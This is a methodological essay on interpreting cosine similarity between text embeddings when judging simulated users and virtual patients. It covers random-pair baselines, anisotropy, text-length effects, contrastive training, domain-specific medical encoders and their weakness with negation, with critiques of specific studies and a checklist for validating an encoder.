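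Researchers have also started to test simulator evaluations by breaking the simulators on purpose. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal, switching to a different writing style or language, and approving plainly broken work. Of four existing sets of measures, the best two caught six of the ten faults and the worst caught none. Some overall scores rose when the simulated users accepted broken work. Researchers could easily test a cosine score the same way by changing the patient's facts, the patient's manner and the language one at a time and recording which changes lower the score.

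## What a cosine value means: baselines, shared directions and text length

The average cosine of 0.871 that Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues took as a sign of realism looks high because a cosine cannot exceed 1. But with many encoders, texts that have nothing to do with each other also get high cosines. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, embedded short texts from seven datasets with 19 encoders and averaged the cosine over random pairs. Six of the results:

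| Encoder | Trained to compare texts | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 0.954 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 |
| BERT-base | no | 0.549 |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 |
| MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 |

A cosine similarity of 0.87 is lower than two random sentences would score with RoBERTa, but with MiniLM-L6 it would usually mean that two texts say nearly the same thing.

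The same cosine can also correspond to very different human ratings, depending on the encoder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with the ratings put on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Yet all six encoders ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. So a cosine can be informative when compared with another from the same encoder, but it is close to meaningless on its own.

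### The narrow cone

If embeddings pointed equally in all directions, the cosine between two unrelated texts would typically differ from 0 by only about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each embedding. For the common size of 768, that is 0.036. Embeddings from language models instead crowd into a narrow cone, so any two of them point in roughly the same direction. This unevenness is called anisotropy.

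For example, replies A and B in the earlier table have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and a cosine of 0.96. An unrelated text D, with the embedding (−0.8, 0.6), has a cosine of 0 with A. Appending the number 3 to all three embeddings raises every dot product by 9 and every squared length from 1 to 10, so a cosine of c becomes (c + 9)/10. The cosine of A and B rises to 0.996, and the cosine of A and D rises to 0.90. The pairs stay in the same order, but cosines that ranged from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) now fall between 0.90 and 1.

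The shared part of the embeddings also makes the centroid long. The average cosine over random pairs is about the square of the centroid's length, so RoBERTa's average of 0.954 corresponds to a centroid of length 0.98.

An encoder can have a high baseline and still rank texts well. Parupudi found that ranking suffers when a few dimensions account for much of the variation between embeddings. In GPT-2, one of the 768 dimensions accounts for 41% of the variance, so the cosine mostly reflects whether two texts agree on that dimension. In E5-large, the most variable dimension accounts for 0.2%. E5-large has a high baseline, with random pairs averaging 0.696, but none of the 18 alternatives to cosine that Parupudi tried did noticeably better with it.

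To test whether the dominant directions were the cause, Parupudi removed the ten strongest from each encoder. On the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, the average rank correlation between cosines and human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions changed little. On the other ten encoders, removing the strongest directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried meaning.

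Word frequency can also distort cosines. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between BERT word embeddings with human judgements. The researchers found that cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even when they controlled for words with several meanings, and traced this to how often the words occur in the training data. Patients' replies consist largely of frequent words, such as "yeah", "no" and "it". However, the study covered single words in one model, and the effect may not be as strong for whole replies in a modern sentence encoder.

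### How training sets the level

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows how arbitrary a cosine can be when training never uses it. The paper studies a simple linear model, of the kind used to recommend films, that learns an embedding for each user and each film and predicts the user's interest from the dot product of the two. Training includes regularization, a penalty on large values that discourages the model from fitting noise. In one common version, the penalty depends only on the product of the two sets of learned factors.

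That leaves the scale of each dimension free. For example, two films might have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user might have (2, 1). The predicted interest is 3 for the first film and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first dimension of every film by 3 and dividing the first dimension of every user by 3 changes the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions and the penalty stay the same, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8, and the data give no reason to prefer either value. In the extreme case where the model has as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of scale gives any two different films a cosine of exactly 0, however much their audiences overlap.

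When the penalty applies to each set of factors separately, this freedom disappears and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five known groups, cosines from the same data looked very different depending on the scaling and the type of penalty.

The proof covers linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, where training combines several kinds of regularization, but they do not demonstrate this. Many sentence encoders escape the exact version of the problem because they learn by contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of paired texts together and pushes unpaired ones apart. As You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, points out, the usual loss for this training contains the cosine itself:

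loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cos(u, vᵢ)/τ) ]

Here u and v are a matching pair, the vᵢ are the texts compared with u, including v, and τ is a small constant called the temperature. Stretching one dimension would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so the scale of each dimension is no longer arbitrary. Steck and colleagues list training on cosine as a remedy.

But this loss does not determine how high the cosines are, because adding the same amount to all of them cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The loss depends only on the gaps between cosines, divided by τ. With τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 gives the matching text exp(5), or about 148, times the weight of an unrelated one, so pushing the unrelated text further away barely reduces the loss. With τ = 0.05, the same gap gives a factor of only 2.7. E5 was trained with τ = 0.01, and Tacheny found that 82.6% of the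 test pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8 with E5-base, while people had rated only 24.5% of the pairs that similar.

Contrastive training therefore justifies comparing cosines within one encoder, where "similar" means similar in the way its training pairs were. It does not justify comparing cosines between encoders, and the justification does not extend to averaged word vectors from a plain language model. Contrastive training also does not reliably predict an encoder's geometry. Parupudi found a few dominant directions in E5-Mistral, which was trained on cosine, but no significant ones in multilingual BERT, which was not.

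### The same comments at different lengths

Even with a fixed encoder, typical cosine values depend on the length of the texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed this by re-examining one of Liu's earlier results. The earlier study covered 6.06 million comments from two Reddit forums, one for questions to conservatives and one for questions to liberals. It reported that conservatives' comments had become more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments had changed far less. It measured similarity by the average cosine between pairs of comments from the same month. The embeddings were averages of word vectors from DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare sentences.

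For the re-analysis, Liu and Shu added BGE and mpnet, two encoders trained for sentence similarity. They also took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so every length had the same authors and topics.

| Encoder | Random pairs in the corpus | Long comments cut to 10 words | The same comments cut to 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
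| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | no steady trend; 0.125 to 0.151 across lengths | |

The rise of 0.064 with DeBERTa is about eight times the 0.0081 that the earlier study reported as a change in conservative discourse. The cosines rose by even more with BGE, so using a proper sentence encoder does not necessarily solve the problem.

Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test, replacing every comment in their sample with a random comment of about the same length, from any month and either political camp. The new sets preserved only the length of each camp's comments in each month. Across 50 such draws, the original analysis still found an average difference between the camps of 0.0072, which is 81% of the 0.0089 it found in the real sample. Conservatives' comments shrank from 109 words on average in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments have lower cosines,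 so conservatives' comments seemed to grow more varied while they were shrinking and then to turn towards sameness. When Liu and Shu sorted comments into five length bands and compared them only within a band, the difference was no longer statistically significant with any of the three encoders.

They repeated the exercise on 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where length had moved in the opposite direction. On two large technical sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and the DeBERTa measure rose by about 1.6 standard deviations. The length placebo rose even more, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, so the DeBERTa increase is not, on its own, good evidence that AI was making answers more uniform.

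The Reddit result is especially credible because an author of the original study overturned that study's finding, and the fault was in the measure, which all of the study's statistical designs shared. But the size of the length effect in one study doesn't predict its size in another. On the Stack Exchange answers, mpnet's cosines fell as texts grew to about 40 words, while BGE's hardly changed. A researcher who uses a new encoder on new texts can't predict even the direction of the effect without measuring it.

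Averaging is part of the explanation. Many encoders build a text's embedding by averaging over its parts, and averages of many things resemble one another. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the geometry for the idealized case in which a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings. If any two sentences, from the same text or different ones, have a cosine of 0.2, then two unrelated texts of ten sentences each have a cosine of 0.2/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.71. Real encoders are not this simple, as mpnet's flat results show. Gao and colleagues also argue that changes of subject within a text matter more than its length. A long text that stays on one subject loses little by averaging, but the convergence is severe when a text moves through several subjects.

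### Why long turns distort dialogue scores

These effects apply to generated dialogue because simulated users usually write more than people do. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, the median user text was 19 words for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users needed 34 words for each part of the task, 40% fewer than any simulator in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared people with simulators in customer-service tasks and found that only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short.

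The effect on a similarity-to-real score depends on which score is used. The pool score amounts to a comparison with the centroid of the human utterances. In the Reddit data, longer comments lay closer to the common direction. The correlation between a comment's cosine with that direction and the logarithm of its length was 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. With encoders like these, a simulator can raise its pool score by writing longer turns. Those turns would also look less diverse, since texts near the common direction are also near one another.

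Extra text can instead lower the matched score. Suppose a human patient answers "About three days", and the virtual patient says exactly that and adds nine sentences on other subjects. Under the same idealized averaging, with a cosine of 0.2 between any two of the ten sentences, the cosine between the two replies is only √(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.53, although the long reply contains the human one word for word. Whether this penalty is fair depends on the purpose. Volunteering nine extra sentences is unrealistic, but a reader of the score will probably take 0.53 to mean that the virtual patient gave a different answer.

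### Making a score readable

Two reference points turn a cosine into something a reader can interpret. The random-pair baseline is the average cosine between unrelated texts of the same kind under the same encoder, such as patients' replies to different questions in different consultations. The real-to-real ceiling is the score that held-out human utterances get when a researcher scores them as if a model had written them. A score can then be placed between them:

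rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A result of 0 means the generated replies are no closer to the human ones than unrelated replies are, and 1 means they are as close as another person's reply would be. The table applies this scale to a matched score of 0.87. Liu and Shu measured the baselines on Reddit, and the ceilings are invented for the example.

| Encoder | Baseline | Ceiling (invented) | Rescaled score for 0.87 |
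|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.960 | −1.50 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.900 | 0.92 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.700 | 1.29 |

The same cosine is worse than chance with DeBERTa, nearly human with BGE and suspiciously good with mpnet, where the researcher should check for copying or generic replies. A narrow range also magnifies errors. In the first row, only 0.036 separates the baseline from the ceiling, so an error of 0.01 in the score shifts the result by 0.28. Kantharuban and Mueller set their pass mark for matching a person's style halfway between two human averages, which corresponds to 0.5 on a scale of this kind.

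The baseline has to come from texts like the ones under study. With mpnet, random pairs had an average cosine of 0.111 on the two political forums and 0.02 on Stack Exchange, presumably because the political forums cover fewer topics. Dialogues in which respiratory patients all answer the same questions would probably have a higher baseline than either.

On the pool score, held-out human utterances and random human pairs both average |m|², so these two reference points can't serve as the ends of a scale. The score is useful only for showing how far the generated text is above or below that value.

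Without baselines, raw scores are hard to interpret even when they improve. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a style encoder to compare simulated participants' messages with real ones. The average cosine rose from 0.88 to 0.97 after the researchers added 14 human messages to the instructions. The 0.88 was therefore a poor score, but without a baseline we can't tell how poor. Even at 0.97, the simulated participants gave board coordinates more often than people did and wrote fewer messages that did only one thing, so the researchers tested their causal claim on real participants' messages.

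A single baseline for all text lengths hides the effect of length on cosine similarity. Among the Reddit comments, random pairs averaged 0.879 with DeBERTa when both had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. The simplest remedy is to sort the texts into length bands, compute the score, baseline and ceiling within each band, and average the results with equal weights. Liu and Shu did this with five bands, cut at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. They recommend it over subtracting the average embedding, which leaves a length effect of its own. Subtracting the average and then rescaling the vectors to length 1 can also reverse a real difference, as they found when they re-analysed an experiment on short stories.

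Banding fails when the generated and human turns barely overlap in length. If half the simulated users write more than 111 words and half the real ones write fewer than 20, some bands will contain only one kind of text. The result to report is then the length mismatch, which is itself a finding about realism and needs no encoder. Cutting the generated turns to human length would allow a comparison, but of text that the simulator did not produce. Where long human turns do exist, a researcher can easily adapt the placebo to the pool score by replacing each generated turn with a random human turn of the same length and scoring the result. If the score hardly changes, the original score reflected little beyond length.

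### A cut-off of 0.40

Researchers often skip the baselines and set a cut-off, such as 0.7 or 0.8, above which two texts count as similar. Tacheny tested a cut-off of 0.8 on the six encoders. People had also rated 29.0% to 73.4% of the passing pairs at least 0.8, depending on the encoder. Tacheny then used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines into human ratings without changing their order. With the converted scores, the same cut-off raised that share to between 79% and 86% for every encoder. But the converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two other datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. A conversion fitted to general sentence pairs would therefore not show how similar two patients' replies are, let alone how realistic a reply is.

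A study of simulated autism patients shows what can go wrong with a fixed cut-off. In *A Proactive Multi-Agent Dialogue Framework for Assessing Social Language Disorder Traits*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions that best bring out unusual uses of language, such as echoing the examiner or swapping pronouns. They tested the questions on a simulated patient built from recorded diagnostic interviews with 35 autistic adolescents and adults. For each question, the simulator finds how another real patient answered a similar one and gives that answer to a language model as a style guide. The study's main result is that its method brought out 82.1% of patients' language traits, compared with 65.5% in the real interviews. This result depends on the simulator behaving like the patients.

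To validate it, Hu and colleagues compared simulated replies with the real patients' replies in the same context. The mean cosine was 0.400, which they counted as meeting their threshold of 0.40 or more for "meaningful semantic alignment". The median was 0.380, so at least half of the individual values fell below the threshold. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.372 to 0.428, so the data can't show that the true average is above 0.40. The interval's width implies an average over about 30 values, presumably one for each patient.

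Hu and colleagues call the threshold "pre-specified" but give no source or reason for it. They also don't name the encoder behind the score. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to look up similar questions, but for the validation they mention only "sentence embeddings". If they used MiniLM for both, the threshold of 0.400 is far above the 0.018 that Parupudi measured for random sentence pairs. If they used E5-large, it is far below the 0.696 measured for that encoder, and a simulator that answered every question at random would probably have passed.

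If the encoder was MiniLM, the 0.400 can be compared with results from the same encoder in another paper. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) checked MiniLM's cosines against human ratings. Pairs with cosines between 0.5 and 0.6 had a median rating of 0.42 out of 1, which the paper describes as sharing some details without being equivalent. In its example from an online forum, pairs with minimal overlap in theme had cosines of 0.45 to 0.50. By that standard, 0.400 is weak evidence of shared content.

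The simulator could still be good. The interviews cover loneliness, friendships and plans for the future, and two real patients may well give answers to the same question that score no higher than 0.400. In that case the simulator is already at the ceiling, and the threshold was too high for any method to clear comfortably. Hu and colleagues had the data to compute the missing figures, which would settle this. Nine of the participants sat the interview twice, about six months apart, so comparing their two sets of answers would give a ceiling for how closely a person matches themselves. Pairing simulated replies with real answers to other questions would give the baseline. A still harder test would be to score the replies that the simulator looked up, which are real patients' words, directly against the target patient's answers. If those replies reach 0.400 without any rewriting, the score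 is no evidence that the language model added anything.

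## Domain-specific sentence encoders

Researchers who score medical dialogue often choose an encoder trained on medical text, because a general one may not place "gunk" near "sputum" or connect lisinopril with blood pressure. For their first study of virtual patients, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues preferred BioClinicalBERT to general-purpose encoders for its "superior ability to capture medically relevant concepts". Whether such an encoder gives more informative cosines depends on how it was trained. "Domain-specific" can describe a language model trained on a lot of text from a field or an encoder trained to compare pairs of texts from that field, and cosines from the two behave very differently.

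### Training on a field's text and training on its sentence pairs

Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, built BioClinicalBERT by further training an existing language model on about 2 million notes from one hospital's intensive care unit. The training hides some of the words in a passage and adjusts the model to predict them, so the model learns which words belong in which clinical contexts. This improved the model's handling of clinical vocabulary. In the starting model, the words nearest to "discharge" included "wave" and "sight", while in the clinical model they all related to running a hospital.

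To evaluate the model, Alsentzer and colleagues trained it further on labelled examples of each task. It was then 82.7% accurate at judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another, compared with 77.6% for plain BERT. They did not test cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built MentalBERT the same way, by continuing BERT's training on 13.7 million sentences from mental health forums on Reddit. They then trained a classifier on top to detect depression, stress and suicidal thoughts. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was higher than BERT's on one set of depression posts (94.6 against 90.9) and lower on another (86.2 against 88.5).

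Both models output a vector for each word or part of a word, and researchers usually average these vectors to get one embedding per reply. The models were not trained to produce similar averages for replies with the same meaning, so the cosine between two averages may not reflect how similar the replies are in meaning.

Contrastive training works on the cosine directly. Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, took a general encoder and trained it on about 2 million pairs of medical texts. The pairs included an article's title with the first sentence of its abstract, a patient's main complaint with the history of the illness in the same hospital note, and a health question with its answer. They then compared the result, MedTE, with 16 other encoders on 51 tasks, such as grouping texts by disease and finding the passage that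 matches a query. Five of the average scores:

| Encoder | Medical text in training | Trained on pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | no | 0.362 |
| BioClinicalBERT | yes | no | 0.349 |
| BGE-base | no | yes | 0.516 |
| BioSimCSE | yes | yes | 0.460 |
| MedTE | yes | yes | 0.578 |

BioClinicalBERT scored slightly below plain BERT, which was trained on less medical text, and well below BGE. BioSimCSE was trained on both medical text and text pairs and still scored below BGE, so the combination doesn't guarantee a better encoder. Khodadad and colleagues designed both the benchmark and MedTE, the top-scoring encoder, so the benchmark may favor MedTE, but they had no stake in how the other encoders ranked.

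Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024) compare encoders more directly in *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*. They took the official descriptions of 100 diagnosis codes, had ChatGPT reword each one ten times, and checked whether each encoder matched the rewordings to the right descriptions. PubMedBERT, a model trained on biomedical articles, was right 48.9% of the time. A version trained further on non-medical pairs of search queries and passages was right 78.1% of the time. The best encoder, a general-purpose one, was right 84.0% of the time.

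Encoders trained on sentence pairs are easy to confuse with those that were not. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses BioClinicalBERT and Sentence-BERT and describes both as designed for sentence-level similarity, though only Sentence-BERT was trained on sentence pairs. The mistake does limited harm there because the paper uses cosine similarity only to find the sentence in a patient's record that is closest to the claim being checked. Separate checks, including one for negation, then decide whether the sentence and the claim agree.

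### How the training pairs define "similar"

Contrastive training works through paired texts in batches and, as explained earlier, raises the cosine of each true pair relative to the other texts in the batch. After many steps, a high cosine means "these two texts could have been a training pair". Whoever chooses the pairs therefore chooses what the score measures. Suppose the text is the reply "Um, yeah, like three days now":

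| Pairs used in training | A partner for this reply | What a high cosine comes to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | "It started three days ago." | The same content, whatever the manner |
| Consecutive turns | "When did the cough start?" | Texts that could belong to one exchange |
| Same author | "Um, no, like, nothing like that." | The same voice, and often the same favourite subjects |

Training on consecutive turns pulls opposite answers towards the same question, and therefore towards each other. For example, "Yes, a bit" and "No, not really" can both follow "Any fever?" A virtual patient who denies a fever that the human patient reported could then get a high matched score. Training on question-and-answer pairs, like some of MedTE's, has the same effect.

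Same-author pairs can also train an encoder to recognize topic when it is supposed to capture style. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) sets the ideal cosine at 1 for any two texts by one author and 0 for texts by different authors. But people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so the encoder can meet much of that target by recognizing topics. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) takes its title from this problem. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a remedy of taking the different-author examples from the same conversation, where topic no longer separates them.

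*StyleDistance* (2024) trains its encoder without using authorship. It uses triplets, each made up of an anchor, a text that should be close to it and a text that should be far from it. The close text shares a feature of style with the anchor, such as the active voice, but is about something else. In half of the triplets, the far text is a paraphrase of the anchor without that feature, so the encoder can't identify the close text by topic.

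When training a sentence encoder, the choice of texts to push apart matters as much as the choice of matching pairs. MedTE trains on batches of 1,024 matching pairs and treats texts from different pairs as non-matches. Such a batch will seldom contain both "I've had a fever since Monday" and "I haven't had a fever since Monday", so training does little to separate their embeddings. An encoder can perform well on random non-matches and still give a symptom and its denial nearly the same embedding.

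### Two studies of virtual patients

In their first study, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues also joined all of a patient's replies into one text per interview and compared those texts, which gave a similarity of 0.842. The reply-level average discussed earlier was 0.871. They interpreted both figures, together with an expert review and a Turing test, as support for realism.

Two clinical educators reviewed 1,094 question-and-answer turns and judged 96.6% successful. The most common fault, in 2.8% of turns, was invented information. In the researchers' example, a patient's mother had a heart attack, but the virtual patient says that both parents did. Their example of an omission is the reply "No heart issues" from the same patient. These mistakes could change a diagnosis, but neither is likely to lower a cosine much, because the first leaves most of the sentence intact and the second stays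 on the subject. The educators found errors that the cosines would probably have missed, which weakens the researchers' claim that the cosines can be used without expert review.

In the Turing test, the students identified only 42% of the virtual patients, and did better with a hint about how computers write. Without the hint, they answered "human" for 78% of the human dialogues and 68% of the virtual ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. With it, the figures were 85% and 48%, a gap of 36 points. The two kinds of dialogue therefore differed in ways that untrained readers could use once they knew what to look for, but the cosine of 0.871 did not reflect this difference.

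The second study supplies a comparison that the first lacked. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues had ten language models from five companies play the patients in 21 respiratory interviews from the same collection. They again used BioClinicalBERT, but added BGE as a general encoder. Besides comparing virtual with human replies, they measured how similar each reply was to the clinician's question just before it:

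| | BioClinicalBERT | BGE |
|---|---|---|
| Question and the human patient's reply | 0.841 | 0.597 |
| Question and a virtual patient's reply, range over ten models | 0.874 to 0.902 | 0.665 to 0.730 |
| Model closest to the human figure | Mixtral-8x7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

A question and its answer have different speakers and purposes and share little more than a subject, yet BioClinicalBERT gives them an average similarity of 0.841. In the first study, a human and a virtual patient answering the same question scored 0.871, only 0.03 higher. The two figures come from different numbers of interviews, so the exact gap is uncertain, but any two on-topic utterances in these interviews would clearly get most of the 0.871. Under BGE, the question-answer baseline is 0.597, which leaves much more room to detect a real resemblance.

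BioClinicalBERT also accepts at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while the human patients' replies averaged about 690 words per interview. Unless the researchers embedded each interview in pieces, the interview-level score of 0.842 leaves out the end of most interviews.

The models' greater closeness to the question is easy to believe, because they repeat the question's wording where people more often just say no. In the first study's sample interview, the clinician asks about a runny nose and the virtual patient answers, "No, I haven't had a runny nose." It answers questions about congestion, a sore throat and trouble swallowing in the same way.

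Both encoders ranked the replies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as most like the human patients' replies, and Mixtral's as least like them. They disagreed on closeness to the question, as the last row of the table shows. Reply length probably explains much of this disagreement. The human patients averaged 12.9 words per reply, compared with 11.8 for GPT-4o, 13.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 89.7 for Mixtral. A 90-word reply that answers the question and then moves on is less similar to the question overall. All the models' replies were closer to the question than the human patients' were, so this effect brought Mixtral nearer to the human figure. As a result, BioClinicalBERT ranked the model with the longest replies as the most human on this measure. The encoders' agreement on the other ranking is also weaker support than it seems, since almost any encoder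 will separate a 90-word answer from a 13-word one.

Resident doctors played the human patients in both studies, so even a perfect score would show only that the virtual patients resemble doctors' ideas of how patients talk. The abstract of the 2025 workshop version of the first study, by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues, nevertheless says that the virtual patients were based on "real doctor–patient dialogues". The second study avoids this overstatement and lists as a limitation that nobody checked its measures against the judgement of clinicians, people who train simulated patients, or learners.

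### Hard pairs

A few deliberately chosen pairs of replies can show what an encoder responds to, which an average over thousands of replies can't. Whether a pair should score as similar depends on whether the encoder is meant to capture content or style, so the table has a column for each.

| Pair of replies | Content encoder should give | Style encoder should give |
|---|---|---|
| "I've had a fever." / "I haven't had a fever." | a low cosine | a high cosine |
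| "I'm coughing up gunk." / "I have a productive cough." | a high cosine | a low cosine |
| "Um, no, nothing like that." / "No, I have not experienced any of those symptoms." | a high cosine | a low cosine |

A single cosine similarity score can't measure both whether virtual patients are accurate and whether they sound like patients. A researcher who wants both needs two encoders, or an encoder for content and a different kind of measure for style.

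Negation is common in these interviews. In the sample interview, more than half of the virtual patient's replies begin with "No". But encoders, including medical ones, often handle negation badly. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained several older kinds of encoder on 1.7 million biomedical articles. Under one of these encoders, sentence pairs that experts had rated highly similar had an average similarity of 0.706, compared with 0.967 for pairs in which one sentence negated the other and 0.983 for pairs that differed by an opposite word. The three groups came in the same order under all six encoders they compared, although each group had only 7 to 13 pairs.

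These results partly reflect how people write test sentences. Writers add only a word or two to negate a sentence, but they replace nearly every word to paraphrase it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a word overlap of about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for faithful rewrites, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on pairs like these, and in 13 of 18 tests every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did.

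Frias then built a balanced set in which reversals and faithful paraphrases had the same word overlap. On these pairs, a BGE encoder gave the paraphrase a higher cosine than the reversal 90% of the time in one task and 79% in the other, where chance is 50%. The encoder in a commercial product that Frias was auditing stayed close to chance. The set has only ten pairs in each condition and one annotator, but it shows that some encoders are sensitive to negation and that a badly designed test can fail to reveal this.

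A realism score, however, has to handle unbalanced text, because real replies differ in wording and meaning at once. The audited product was a check meant to block rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, using a cosine below 0.60 as the test. It caught none of 56 such changes, which all scored at least 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.9608. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

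Embeddings have an advantage over word matching when comparing lay and clinical wording. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) gave a language model the same case in different registers and used word matching to measure how much information its output kept. When the case used the language of a less educated patient, the score for the main symptom fell from 40.4% to 10.7%, while scores for other kinds of information barely changed. The output still included the symptom, but in the patient's words, "a heavy pressure in the chest", where the scoring expected "retrosternal crushing pain". A good content encoder should give those two phrases a high cosine similarity.

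Training an encoder on medical text does not ensure that it will match lay descriptions to clinical terms. Some of Excoffier and colleagues' rewordings are close to lay speech, such as "Heart deterioration" for heart failure. The three best general encoders matched that one correctly, but the three best medical models did not. All six failed on "Pregnancy in the wrong place", a plain description of ectopic pregnancy.

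The register pair in the table's last row tests the style encoder more than the content encoder. The easiest way to build such pairs is to have someone rewrite a patient's reply formally without changing any facts, and to compare the rewrite with another reply by the same patient on a different subject. A style encoder passes if it places the patient's two replies closer together than the original reply and its rewrite, and a content encoder passes if it does the opposite.

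### Validating a new domain encoder

A researcher who has trained a domain encoder, or downloaded one that nobody has tested on dialogue, can check it in a few days with the following steps.

1. Decide what "similar" should mean, and build triplets from real replies in the field. Each has an anchor, a reply that should be closer to it and one that should be farther away. For denials, *BRIDGE* (2025) lists a set of 2,376 clinical phrases and sentences that physicians labelled as affirmed or negated. For lay wording, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compiled 71,386 pairs of lay and clinical phrases, which can replace one another inside a reply. The closer reply should share as many words with the anchor as the farther one does, at least in half of the triplets, so that word overlap can't decide the result.

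2. Have several experts judge each triplet without seeing the encoder's answer. If they disagree, the triplet is unclear and belongs in a separate group. Their rate of agreement also shows the best result that the encoder could be expected to reach.

3. Count how often the encoder agrees with the experts, separately for denials, lay wording and register. Guessing gets 50%, and with 100 triplets of a kind it can easily land anywhere between 40% and 60%, so a result of 58% means nothing. Run a general encoder and a simple count of shared words on the same triplets. If the domain encoder doesn't beat both, there is no reason to use it.

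4. Compute the random-pair baseline on human replies of about the same length as the generated ones, for the reasons given in the previous section. Then compute the average cosine between a question and its human reply, as the second virtual patient study did. If this second figure is close to the scores of the generated replies, the scores mostly reflect topic.

5. Test on speakers whose words were not in the training data. An encoder trained on a patient's replies may recognize that patient's habits or complaint, which inflates its accuracy. New writers of test pairs matter as well. Frias fitted a combination of cosine and word overlap on the balanced set, to detect changed meaning, and then tested it unchanged on two other sets of pairs. It reached an accuracy of 0.750 on one of them. On the other, which came from a separate writing session, it reached 0.533, which is close to guessing.

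6. Keep the reference utterances out of the training text. Otherwise the encoder has already adjusted to them, and scores against them no longer predict scores against new conversations. Khodadad and colleagues removed their benchmark's texts from the training data. Alsentzer and colleagues left in the hospital notes that some of their test tasks drew on, judging the effect negligible because there were so few of them. That is more defensible for predicting hidden words than for contrastive training, which moves the embeddings of the paired texts directly. The virtual patient studies are safe in this respect with BioClinicalBERT, which dates from 2019, since the interviews came out in 2022.

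### Where a domain encoder is worth using

Domain encoders that pass such checks can be clearly better than general ones. Blagec and colleagues compared an encoder trained on biomedical articles with the same type of encoder trained on Wikipedia. The biomedical encoder's cosines correlated at 0.798 with experts' similarity ratings, against 0.44 for the other. Both encoders predate the large contrastive encoders, which have closed much of the gap, but a field's vocabulary evidently matters in texts that use it heavily.

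MedTE's results suggest that domain-specific encoders keep an advantage on the kinds of text least common in general encoders' training data. MedTE averaged 0.61 on hospital notes, against 0.57 for the best general encoder, and 0.81 against 0.72 on descriptions of clinical trials. On biology preprints it was behind, with 0.86 against 0.90. However, none of the benchmark's sources is recorded conversation, and patients mostly use everyday words. In a respiratory interview, the technical words are mainly drug names and diagnoses, in a handful of replies. Many more replies depend on technical words in a follow-up visit for heart failure, or in a forum where people discuss psychiatric medication by its abbreviations.

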